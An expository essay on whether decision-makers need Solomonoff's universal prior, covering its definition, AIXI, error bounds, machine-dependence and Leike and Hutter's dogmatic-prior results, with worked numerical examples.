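# Do Decision-Makers Need the Universal Prior?

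## What the universal prior is and how it yields a decision

The universal prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives less probability to hypotheses whose shortest programs are longer. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the early 1960s as a foundation for induction, the inference from past observations to future ones. Some people who study decisions think that rational choice under deep uncertainty, where nobody has a trusted model of the situation, depends on something like it. Others think that a decision-maker can do well without it, or that relying on it would expose her to a peculiar kind of manipulation.

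In the standard theory of choice, a decision-maker maximises expected utility. For each option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she values it) by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the largest total. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observes that this settles what a rational agent should do in an uncertain world, provided that she knows the true probabilities. Usually she does not. She can revise the probabilities she has by Bayes's rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescaling so that the total is one. But two hypotheses that fit the data equally well keep the ratio they started with, however much data arrives, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric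 General Reinforcement Learning*. So she needs a prior, a set of starting probabilities that does not come from the evidence, and it should not give the true hypothesis a probability of zero.

Solomonoff met this problem as a student at the University of Chicago, where the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was trying to derive probabilities from logic alone. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. He set out the basic ideas in a technical report in November 1960 and developed them in a two-part paper in 1964. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) treated induction as continuing a sequence of symbols, and made the prior probability of a sequence depend on the lengths of the computer inputs that produce it. By 1975 he was also considering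 decisions. In an abstract from that year, reprinted in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he recommended his methods because they give probability values usable "with decision theory to make critical decisions".

### Programs and their lengths

A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. A sequence is computable if some program can print as many of its symbols as we want, in order. A universal machine is a computer that can run every program. Given a description of any other machine, followed by that machine's input, it produces the same output as that machine would.

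These notions give a measure of simplicity, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on the chosen universal machine and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short program can print them using a counter. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near two million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Changing the universal machine changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits. The measure is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached the idea independently of Solomonoff. Gács and Vitányi recount that Solomonoff reached it as a by-product of his search for a prior.

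The natural way to turn program lengths into probabilities is to give a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n), so that each extra bit halves the weight. If every string counts as a program, however, the weights add up to infinity, because the 2^n strings of each length n contribute 1 to the total. Solomonoff's 1960 report handled this with an ad hoc damping factor. A cleaner solution is to use a prefix-free code, a set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. No prefix-free set can exceed that total, because a program's weight is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses begins with it, and a series can begin with at most one program in the set.

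### The prior and the forecast

The coin tosses also give the shortest definition of the universal prior. Take a universal machine that reads its input from left to right and prints its output from left to right, never erasing anything. Feed it random bits. The universal prior probability M(x) is the chance that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

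Here |p| is the length of p in bits. In Gács and Vitányi's version, the sum includes a program only if no shorter beginning of it produces x, so the programs in the sum form a prefix-free set.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares the universal prior with a uniform prior over histories. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over all possible histories can learn nothing from data, because whatever she has seen, she still considers 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. The universal prior instead spreads probability evenly over descriptions of histories. This makes a history with a short description more probable, because random coin tosses are more likely to produce a short description than a long one.

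Every program that yields the data contributes to the sum, but the shortest ones account for most of it. Gács and Vitányi state that if the shortest program whose output begins with x has k bits, then −log₂ M(x) lies between k − 2 log₂ k and k. For a shortest program of 1,000 bits, the range is about 980 to 1,000.

Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning M on the data. After the data x, the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x). Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than one; Solomonoff preferred to rescale them. A larger difficulty is that no procedure computes M exactly, so anyone who wants to use it has to approximate it.

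A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the data so far are 0101, and that only two programs on the chosen machine produce them. (A real universal machine has infinitely many.) One program has 5 bits, prints "01" over and over, and so predicts 0 next. The other has 9 bits; it prints 0101 and then an endless run of 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512. The probability of 0 is therefore

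(1/32) / (1/32 + 1/512) = 16/17,

or about 94 per cent, and the probability of 1 is 1/17. Both programs fit the data perfectly, so the preference of sixteen to one comes entirely from the four bits of difference in length. If the next symbol turns out to be 1 after all, the 5-bit program drops out and the 9-bit program takes over with probability 1.

Suppose the decision-maker must choose between two bets on the next symbol, and her utility is the amount she wins. Bet A pays 10 if the symbol is 0, bet B pays 100 if it is 1, and a losing bet pays nothing. Bet A is worth 10 × 16/17, or about 9.4, and bet B is worth 100 × 1/17, or about 5.9, so she takes A. But her choice is sensitive to program length. If the second program were one bit shorter, its weight would be 1/256 and the odds would be eight to one. Bet A would then be worth about 8.9 and bet B about 11.1, so she would take B. A long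 program can therefore determine her choice when the stakes on the improbable outcome it predicts are large.

### Hypotheses that give odds

Both programs in the example fix the next symbol outright. Many hypotheses worth considering only give odds for it, such as the hypothesis that the symbols come from a fair coin. The universal prior has a second form that displays these hypotheses openly. Let ν stand for a hypothesis, ν(x) for the probability it gives to data that begin with x, and K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Then

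M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with weights w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).

The sum includes every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that rise towards the true value. Leike credits Wood and colleagues (2011) with proving that the two definitions are equivalent.

The fair coin shows how the two forms agree. Suppose a 3-bit instruction makes the machine copy the rest of its input to its output. A program that prints 0101 this way needs those 3 bits plus the four symbols, so it is 7 bits long and has a weight of 1/128. In the second form, the fair-coin hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/8 and gives 0101 a probability of 1/16, and the product is again 1/128. A hypothesis's contribution therefore shrinks with the length of its description, and shrinks further with each symbol it fails to predict. Adding the fair coin to the earlier pair of programs lowers the probability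 of 0 from 16/17 to 6/7, which is enough to make bet B better, with an expected value of about 14.3 against 8.6.

The weights can be defined in more than one way. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defines the weight of a hypothesis as the chance that random bits spell out any of its encodings, so a hypothesis with very many encodings can get more weight than the length of its shortest program would suggest.

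### From a bet to a course of action

A bet on the next symbol does not affect the source of the symbols, but most decisions affect what an agent will see and what she can do afterwards. Hutter models such decisions as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that maps the history of actions, observations and rewards to the next action. An environment maps that history and the latest action to probabilities for the next observation and reward.

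The value of a policy π in an environment ν, written V_ν(π), is the total reward that the agent can expect from following π in ν. Hutter adds up the rewards over a finite lifetime, while Leike gives later rewards less weight so that even an endless sum stays finite. If the agent knew her environment, she would adopt the policy with the highest value in it. When she does not know it, she averages over the candidates:

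V(π) = Σ w(ν | h) V_ν(π).

The weight w(ν | h) is the probability of environment ν given the history h, calculated with Bayes's rule. Under the expected-utility rule, an agent that alternates between acting and observing follows a policy π that maximizes V(π).

The two bets can illustrate the difference the sequence makes. If the decision-maker in the original two-program example pays a fee to see the next symbol before she bets, she sees 0 with probability 16/17 and collects 10 on bet A, or sees 1 with probability 1/17 and collects 100 on bet B. This policy is worth 260/17, or about 15.3, before the fee, while betting on A without looking is worth about 9.4. She should therefore pay up to about 5.9 to look. She needs no separate rule about curiosity, because the average already includes the value of the information.

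AIXI is the idealised agent that follows this rule with a universal prior over environments. Hutter introduced it in 2000 and offers it as a mathematical definition of artificial intelligence with unlimited computing power. Each program in its prior takes the agent's actions as input, outputs observations and rewards, and starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. AIXI discards the programs that contradict the history and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward under those that remain. It then receives the next observation and reward and repeats the calculation. Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs the exact universal prior. It is the limiting case of a wider class of agents, the users of the universal prior, who base their decisions on the prior or an approximation to it.

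### Two assumptions behind the rule

Realizability is the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Bayes's rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses it starts with, so if the true process is missing, the reasoner can become confident in the least bad of several wrong answers. The universal prior covers a very large set of hypotheses, and realizability here means that some program could generate the user's data or their probabilities. Leike considers this a weak assumption. He argues that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

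The universal prior can still predict well when realizability fails. Leike considers a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, a process that is not on the universal prior's list. Forecasts of the next toss still succeed, with errors that become vanishingly rare, because the list contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to the true one. But the user never gets the exact long-run frequency right, because her prior gave it probability zero. A world that contains the user herself is a harder case, because if she really computes with M, part of that world does something no program can do.

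The other assumption is that the user is separate from her world. AIXI is a Cartesian agent, named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, and it does not model itself as part of the world. In what Leike calls the dualistic model, the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through observations and rewards. Hutter's diagram even gives each a private working memory that the other cannot reach. This is accurate for a program that plays chess, as Leike says, but false for a robot or a person, whose thinking happens inside the world and depends on it. He judged in 2016 that decision theory for such embedded agents was still underdeveloped.

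The Cartesian picture also affects what a hypothesis has to contain. The universal prior ranks programs by whether they reproduce the user's data, so a program that simulates physics, however faithfully, must also pick out the features of its simulated world that the user receives as observations. The instructions for doing this count towards the program's length.

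## The case for basing decisions on the universal prior

People who call the universal prior essential to rational decisions may be making any of three claims. The first is that a rational agent actually calculates the prior and uses it to weigh her options. The second is that the prior is a standard for judging practical methods, though nobody can reach it. The third is that anyone who reasons competently already approximates the prior, perhaps without having heard of it. Each claim needs its own argument. For instance, a proof that the prior predicts well supports using it as a standard, but is little evidence of how good reasoners think.

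Nobody can carry out the procedure exactly, because no program computes the prior. Solomonoff made the more modest claim in 1997 that the theory can still serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems". Hutter (2007) quotes this remark in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* and agrees, adding that practitioners have to approximate the standard crudely. His examples include ordinary file compressors and statistical methods that look for the shortest description of the data, which people have applied successfully to many problems. The main argument for the standard is a theorem that limits the user's total error.

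### The bound on total error

The theorem starts from the second form of the prior, M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with each weight w(ν) set to exactly 2^(−K(ν)). No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For any computable hypothesis μ and any data x, therefore,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

This property is known as dominance. If a hypothesis has a 10-bit description, M gives any data at least 1/1,024 of the probability which that hypothesis gives them. (For the coin-tossing form of M, the inequality holds up to a constant factor, which adds a fixed number of bits to the bounds below.)

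Suppose we score forecasters by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the symbol that came up. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/8 costs three bits. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so a forecaster's total log loss on x is −log₂ of the probability she gave to x. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

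−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The user's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the data. This holds for every string, even if μ is not the true hypothesis. It therefore limits the user's regret, which is how much worse she does in total than the best member of a comparison class. The class can include any computable forecaster, although the limit is looser for forecasters that take longer to describe.

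The earlier example included a 5-bit program that prints "01" over and over. If the data follow that pattern forever, the user's total log loss is at most five bits. She loses at least one bit whenever she gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so she can do this at most five times.

A similar bound applies to the probabilities themselves. Suppose that μ is true and that the symbols are 0s and 1s. Let p be the true probability that the next symbol is 1, and m the probability that the user gives it. Her expected extra log loss on that symbol is the relative entropy between the two forecasts, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that this is at least 2(m − p)²/ln 2 bits. All the extra losses together come to at most K(μ) bits, so

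Σ E[(m − p)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

where E stands for the average over data generated by μ, and the sum runs over all the forecasts she will ever make. Hutter proves a bound of the same kind for another measure of distance, which also covers data with more than two symbols.

If K(μ) is 100 bits, the summed squared error is at most about 34.7. A forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this sum, so the user should expect no more than about 3,470 such forecasts, however many she makes in total.

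Hutter extends the result to decisions. Suppose that each decision can cost between 0 and 1, and that the decisions do not affect the data. Let L(μ) be the expected total loss of someone who knows the true probabilities and always chooses the best action, and let L(M) be that of a user who chooses by M. Then

√L(M) ≤ √L(μ) + √(2 K(μ) ln 2).

For a hypothesis of 100 bits, the last term is about 11.8. If the informed person loses 10,000 in total, the user loses at most about 12,500, or 25 per cent more; if the informed person loses a million, the user's maximum is about 1,024,000, or 2.4 per cent more. Over a long run of bets, then, not knowing the true probabilities adds almost nothing to her loss per bet. This guarantee does not apply to an agent whose actions change what she observes.

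### What the bound does and does not count

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter notes that after a fixed number of observations, it gives no guarantee about the next one. This matters when some decisions are much more important than others. Suppose a user makes a million decisions in which she can lose a millionth of a unit each, and one in which she can lose a whole unit. For a 100-bit hypothesis, the bound allows more than 100 units of extra loss, so it would still hold if she got the important decision completely wrong.

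Hutter's sunrise example shows how M's errors can cluster. After n sunrises, the probability M gives to the sun failing to rise the next day is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most values of n this is no more than 1/n, but it is higher for large numbers with very short descriptions. For example, M gives a higher probability to a failed sunrise after 2^20 (1,048,576) days than after a typical number of days of similar size. The bound on total error prevents such spikes from being too large too often. Hutter finds them odd but not absurd, since people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The spikes matter more in the argument about manipulation, which concerns programs that match the data until a chosen moment and then depart from it.

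In other cases, the bound is far too pessimistic. Hutter imagines a sequence that repeats one picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total error then allows on the order of a million errors, even though the user has all million bits in her data after the first picture. Hutter gives a second bound for this situation, which limits future errors by the length of the shortest description of μ *given the data so far*, plus a small term that depends on the number of observations. After one picture, that limit falls to a small constant.

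The bounds also concern forecasts, and a user can forecast correctly while being wrong about what produces her data. No evidence can decide between two programs that always give the same output, even if one describes the real world and the other describes a very different one. A user betting on the next symbol can ignore the difference, but it matters to someone who cares about events she will never observe, such as a donor who will never learn what her gift achieved.

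### Whether another prior could do better

Hutter argues that no other prior can offer a much tighter bound than the universal prior. If a c-bit program can calculate a rival prior that gives μ the weight w′, the rival's bound on extra log loss is −log₂ w′ bits. But we can also use the rival prior to describe μ. We write down the c-bit program, then pick out μ with a code of about −log₂ w′ bits, since a good code gives short names to hypotheses with large weights. K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ, so it is at most −log₂ w′ + c, up to a constant. The rival's bound can therefore beat the universal prior's by at most about c bits. Hutter adds that for most hypotheses, any method will make errors in proportion to K(μ).

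The comparison still holds when the true process is uncomputable. The expected total log loss of the universal prior M exceeds that of any computable mixture of hypotheses by at most about the length of a program for the mixture. Such mixtures include the standard statistical models with continuous parameters. A statistician who learns a coin's bias with one of these models has an extra loss, compared with someone who knows the bias, that grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. If the bias is computable, the extra loss from using M stays below a fixed limit.

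In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter also appeals to Pareto optimality, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well as the universal mixture in every environment and better in at least one. He concludes that sequence prediction "possesses a universally optimal solution". But Pareto optimality is a weak reason to prefer the universal prior, because his later paper states the same property for any mixture that gives every hypothesis in its class a positive weight, even one whose weights favour complicated hypotheses. The comparison with rival priors gives a better reason to treat the universal prior as a standard.

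It gives less support to the claim that competent reasoners approximate the prior. If the data come from μ, the forecasts of M approach the true probabilities, and so do those of any other forecaster who learns well. The data therefore bring the two sets of forecasts into agreement, even if they are based on different hypotheses. The forecasts may still differ early on or after an event to which both gave a low probability.

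### Priors that leave out the truth

Another argument for the universal prior starts from the failures of narrower priors. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe a scientist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She treats every value for the proportion of black ravens as equally likely and observes n ravens, all of them black. Bayes's rule then gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be black (Laplace's rule of succession). After 1,000 ravens, this is 99.9 per cent. But the hypothesis that *all* ravens are black still has a probability of zero, because it corresponds to a single point on a continuous scale and her prior gave no single point any weight.

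Assuming that the number of ravens is finite hardly helps. If there are a million ravens, then after 1,000 black ones the probability that all the rest are black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The scientist can solve the problem by reserving half of her initial probability for the hypothesis that all ravens are black. After 100 black ravens, the probability of that hypothesis is 101/102, or about 99 per cent.

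Having given one hypothesis some initial probability, she has no good reason to refuse it to others. She might want to confirm that a coin is fair or that a die shows a six exactly one time in six, and each of these hypotheses needs some initial probability too. Rathmanner and Hutter see the universal prior as the natural end of this process, because it gives positive weight to every value that a program can compute. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, and Occam's razor, which favors simple ones. They call the result "completely objective".

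The scientist with the narrow prior still predicted ravens well despite her failure, but other cases are worse. Suppose she applies Laplace's rule to the sequence 010101… Her hypotheses are all coins of fixed bias, which ignore the order of the symbols, and she never gives the correct next symbol more than an even chance. After a million symbols she has lost more than a million bits, and further data will not help. A user of the universal prior on the toy machine loses at most five bits on the same sequence.

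This is a good reason to have a wide prior, but it is less clear whether the prior has to include every program. A forecaster who adds all short repeating patterns to her list will also handle 010101…, and she will go wrong only when she meets a kind of pattern she left out. Defenders of the universal prior can reply that she cannot know in advance which patterns those will be.

### Why program length should set the weights

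A prior that includes every program must eventually give less weight to longer ones. No prior can give more than 100 programs a probability of 1/100 or higher, because the total would exceed 1. Beyond some length, then, every program has a probability below 1/100, and the same reasoning works for one in a million or any other threshold. This is a form of Occam's razor that does not require assuming that the world is simple.

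It is a very weak form, however, because a prior could satisfy it and still give increasing weight to longer programs up to a billion bits, declining only after that. It could also swap the weights of a short program and a very long one. The counting argument therefore shows that anyone who spreads her probability over all programs must treat sufficiently long ones as improbable, but not that each extra bit should halve the weight, as the universal prior requires.

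In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derive the halving from four principles about how an agent behaves. A hidden program on a given universal machine produces a sequence of bits, and the agent has to guess a program for the sequence. Her reward depends on her guess and the hidden program.

Under Sunehag and Hutter's principle of computability, an agent must make her predictions by choosing a program, which fixes the hypotheses she considers. Rationality constrains the bets she accepts: if she accepts a bet, she must be willing to refuse the opposite one; if she accepts two bets, she must accept them together; and she may not refuse a sure gain. Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent who meets these conditions acts as if she assigned each program a probability and maximised her expected reward.

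Indifference requires that her initial choice depend only on the rewards and the lengths of the programs. If she treats each successive bit of the hidden program as equally likely to be 0 or 1, a program of n bits gets a weight of 2^(−n). Time consistency requires that she keep the rest of her prediction when an observation agrees with it. If she predicted 0110 and then sees 0, she should still predict 110. This principle leads to Bayes's rule because it keeps the relative weights of the programs that fit the observations fixed. The four principles together give Solomonoff induction, and replacing sequences with environments that respond to actions gives AIXI.

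Sunehag and Hutter point out that the derivation needs all four principles. Without rationality, for example, the agent could choose the same short program every time. The argument comes closest to supporting the universal prior as a procedure, since an agent who follows the principles behaves as if she were calculating it. However, no computer could calculate it exactly.

The proof also assumes that the rewards shrink towards zero for programs further down the list. If they do not, the agent's preferences may not correspond to ordinary probabilities unless she meets a further condition. This is a substantial assumption, since decision-makers often worry about improbable hypotheses with high stakes.

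Most people who accept Bayesian decision theory already accept something like rationality and time consistency, so the dispute is likely to be about indifference, which links weight to length. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate indifference with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If a code first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges, indifference at each step gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code has a separate letter for each object, each gets 1/3. The principle gives an answer only after someone has chosen a code, and in their derivation the universal machine supplies the code.

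### How much depends on the choice of machine

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) lists this dependence on the machine among the well-known problems for the theory. The usual reply is that switching machines changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, b. The bound on extra log loss then grows by at most b bits.

How reassuring this is depends on the size of b. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complicated, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They regard such machines as unnatural and propose using only machines that a short program can imitate on an agreed reference machine. But they admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. Hutter suggests the more practical remedy of counting all our scientific knowledge as part of the data. The data string is then so long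 that reasonable machines give similar predictions.

Hutter's remedy works best for questions on which there is already plenty of relevant data. Decisions under deep uncertainty usually concern questions with little such data, such as whether an unprecedented event will occur, and the user's forecast may still depend heavily on her choice of machine. The difference between machines is finite, but that does not help her if it outweighs all the evidence she will ever collect. Other Bayesians are no better off, since they also have to choose a prior with no guarantee that the evidence will correct it in time, but the universal prior was supposed to spare her that choice. The arguments so far make it a respectable ideal for long-run forecasting, but they give much weaker grounds for using it to settle a single decision on limited evidence.

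Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AIXI, is less troubled by the choice of machine. In *Responses to ~All Criticisms of AIXI* (2025), he accepts that the choice builds some knowledge into the prior, which he considers natural because a concept can be simpler in one language than in another. He points out that AIXI still learns to predict what happens under the policy it follows, and that people could correct its mistaken beliefs by giving it a suitable history to learn from. He thinks no one can expect more from a general agent.

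Wyeth treats AIXI as a standard for real agents, which must economise on computation and approach AIXI as they get more of it. He says even its critics usually accept it as an excellent model of superintelligence in a restricted setting, so it would be useful to establish exactly where it fails. His series *AIXI Agent Foundations* proposes AIXI theory as a central framework for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal and artificial agents reason. He has since called the essay's original title, which promised rebuttals of nearly all criticisms, "a drastic overstatement". He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not precise enough.

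## Where the guarantees stop for an agent that must compute and act

The bounds on the universal prior's errors apply to a forecaster who has already chosen a universal machine, can compute without limit, and only observes the data. A real decision-maker has to choose the machine, stop computing at some point, and act, and she may be in a world that no program can generate.

### How much the choice of machine can matter

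The usual reassurance about the choice of machine is the invariance theorem, which shows that this choice changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. The limit comes from the length of a compiler, a program that makes one universal machine imitate another.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a draft chapter on the philosophy of universal prediction, points out that the theorem makes the difference in complexity per symbol between any two fixed machines shrink to zero as the data grow. But if the data are fixed first, we can choose machines that make the difference in complexity as large as we like, along with the ratio between the probabilities they give the data. Someone who has to decide today has a fixed amount of data, so the theorem doesn't limit how much her choice of machine can affect her forecast.

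Sven Neth gives an example in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* in which the data so far are ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, which needs a counter. But on some universal machines the second program is shorter, and users of those machines may expect a 1 next. Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" has a shorter program than "all emeralds are grue" only on a machine whose basic instructions make green easier to express than grue.

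We can calculate how much evidence would make up for a bad choice of machine. Suppose the odds two machines assign between two hypotheses differ by 20 bits, a factor of about a million. If one hypothesis gives each observation twice the probability that the other does, each observation shifts the odds by one bit, and 20 observations cancel the difference. A weather forecaster who makes one observation a day can collect these in three weeks. But if the two hypotheses assign the same probability to everything observed so far, as "green" and "grue" do, past data cannot shift the odds.

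Defenders reply that the disagreement disappears in the long run. Each universal prior dominates every other, so it gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives them. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the two users' forecasts of everything still to come will therefore converge, and each user is certain of this in advance. Two universal priors never agree on some exceptional sequences, but both give these sequences a total probability of zero. The theorem gives no time by which the forecasts will be close, and Neth accepts their eventual agreement only as a kind of long-run objectivity.

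Another reply is to look for a natural machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt, in which universal machines simulate one another at random, and shorter compilers make a simulation more likely. He hoped the process would settle into stable proportions that could serve as weights for the machines, but no such proportions exist.

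Choosing a machine also amounts to choosing a prior. Sterkenburg describes a theorem that varying the machine produces exactly the same family of priors as varying the weights on the hypotheses, provided the weights are positive and computable. The family is the same even if the machine reads bits from a biased coin instead of a fair one. The guarantee that these priors predict well therefore comes from dominance, not from halving the weight for each extra bit. All of these priors share dominance, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

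### A pattern that a computable forecaster cannot learn

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Carnap's attempt to find a logic of induction. He said a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, and he proved that no method can meet both conditions.

For any computable forecaster, we can construct a binary sequence that starts with 0. Each later symbol is 1 if the forecaster, given the sequence so far, assigns 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the forecaster is. But after the first 0, the forecaster never gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on each symbol, while someone who knew the procedure would lose nothing.

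Laplace's rule of succession shows how this works. After a single 0, the rule gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the procedure picks 1 next. After 01 it gives 1/2, so the procedure picks 0. After 010 it gives 2/5, so the procedure picks 1. The result is 010101…, the same sequence that defeated the scientist with the narrow prior. She could add alternating patterns to her hypotheses, but her new forecasting rule would also be computable, so the procedure would produce another sequence that defeats it.

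The universal prior escapes Putnam's argument only because it is uncomputable. We can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but we never know how close it is. A forecast is harder to approximate because it is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Both totals keep rising as we find more programs, so the ratio can move in either direction.

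Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approach the forecasts from below. If one could, we could write 1s until its estimated probability of another 1 passed 1/2, insert a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the universal prior would lose more than one bit at every inserted 0. Its total loss would be infinite, which contradicts the bound on total error. The best available procedure produces estimates that converge on the right forecast, with no guarantee that each is better than the last.

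This matters for decisions because the user has to stop adding programs at some point. In the earlier example with the data 0101, adding the fair-coin program switched her from bet A to bet B. If she stops before she finds it, she cannot tell that another program would change her mind. She cannot follow an uncomputable rule for when to stop, and a computable rule would make her whole method computable, so Putnam's argument would apply to it.

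### Approximations that need not agree

Solomonoff answered that an uncomputable theory can still be a standard to approximate. The simplest approximation limits how long each program may run, and raising the limit brings the results closer to the universal prior. Neth grants that such a standard may be valuable, but argues that defenders cannot combine this answer with their answer about the choice of machine.

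His argument starts from the fact that every computable prior must assign probability zero to some whole infinite sequence, a diagonal sequence of the kind Putnam constructed. Another computable prior may assign the same sequence a positive probability. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't cover priors that differ in this way over what is possible, so the predictions of two approximations to the universal prior may never converge.

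Two simple priors illustrate this. One user treats every history as equally likely, so her diagonal sequence is an endless run of zeros. Another divides her probability equally between a fair coin and an endless run of zeros. After ten zeros, the second user is more than 99.9 per cent confident that the next symbol will be 0, while the first remains at 50 per cent forever. Neth also cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first prior's user must give positive probability to the two becoming as far apart as possible while they learn the same evidence.

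If the defender accepts only approximations that rule out the same sequences, everyone who uses them will share an assumption about which patterns cannot occur, because each approximation rules out at least one computable sequence. The universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. Neth concludes that the defender has to choose between the universal prior, which would lead people to agree eventually but which nobody can use, and usable approximations, which may leave subjective differences in place forever.

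The defender might object that her probabilities come from the universal prior and the approximations are only tools for estimating them. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if an agent could adopt an uncomputable prior, but he doubts that any physical agent can. His doubt is reasonable if an agent's probabilities are whatever explains its bets, since a computable process produces them. It has less force against a person who uses the prior to define the right answer and regards her own numbers as estimates. She still needs a reason to trust one estimate more than another, and the definition does not give her one.

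Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate the prior rules out very little, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on running time. An argument for one particular machine would make the advice more specific, but it could not rest on the universal prior's guarantees, since all universal machines share them. Both he and Neth argue against the idea that approximating the ideal gives a method special authority. Neither shows that practical approximations predict badly.

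### The dogmatic prior

So far, the user has only made forecasts, which don't affect the data. When the data depend on her actions, even an exact universal prior can lead to disaster. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing a prior they call dogmatic, which makes AIXI follow almost any rule we choose.

Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0. Choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and start with an ordinary universal prior over environments. Now define an additional environment, called the trap. As long as the agent does nothing, the trap produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the ordinary prior. Once the agent does anything else, the trap gives a reward of 0 forever. Finally, form a new prior that gives the trap 100 times as much weight as the whole ordinary prior.

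The new prior is still universal, because every environment keeps a positive weight. But if the agent does nothing, she cannot learn that the trap is unreal. The trap and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything she sees, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1. If she acts, she expects a reward of 0 with probability 100/101. Even if acting had the highest possible value under the ordinary prior, it would be worth at most 1/101 overall, or just under 0.01. If doing nothing is worth 0.2, she will do nothing. She will consider acting only if the expected value of doing nothing falls to about 0.01 or below.

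In the discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter describes an agent that uses a prior of this kind and keeps printing "I am stupid". The commenter stresses that the hypothesis of hell must predict the same rewards and observations as the ordinary prior while the agent obeys. If it predicted a different reward for obedience, the agent would soon notice the difference and stop believing in it.

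Leike and Hutter apply the result to a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct symbol. A policy that gets every third symbol right averages a reward of 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior can still stick to it. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat doesn't affect its choice, and AIXI succeeds. An agent choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs can likewise get stuck on any machine with a positive average payoff.

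### Why there is no invariance theorem for AIXI

If a forecaster's prior reduced the weight of every hypothesis by a factor of 200, she would lose at most eight extra bits over her whole life. After each mistake, she would see the correct symbol and use it to correct her weights. The dogmatic agent, however, has a false belief about what would happen if she acted, and she never receives the observation that would refute it. A modest change in the prior can therefore deprive her of almost everything she could have gained.

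Leike and Hutter show that this can happen with any universal prior as the starting point. For every computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI earn nearly the same rewards as that policy in every environment. They also consider Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the measure. If the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest.

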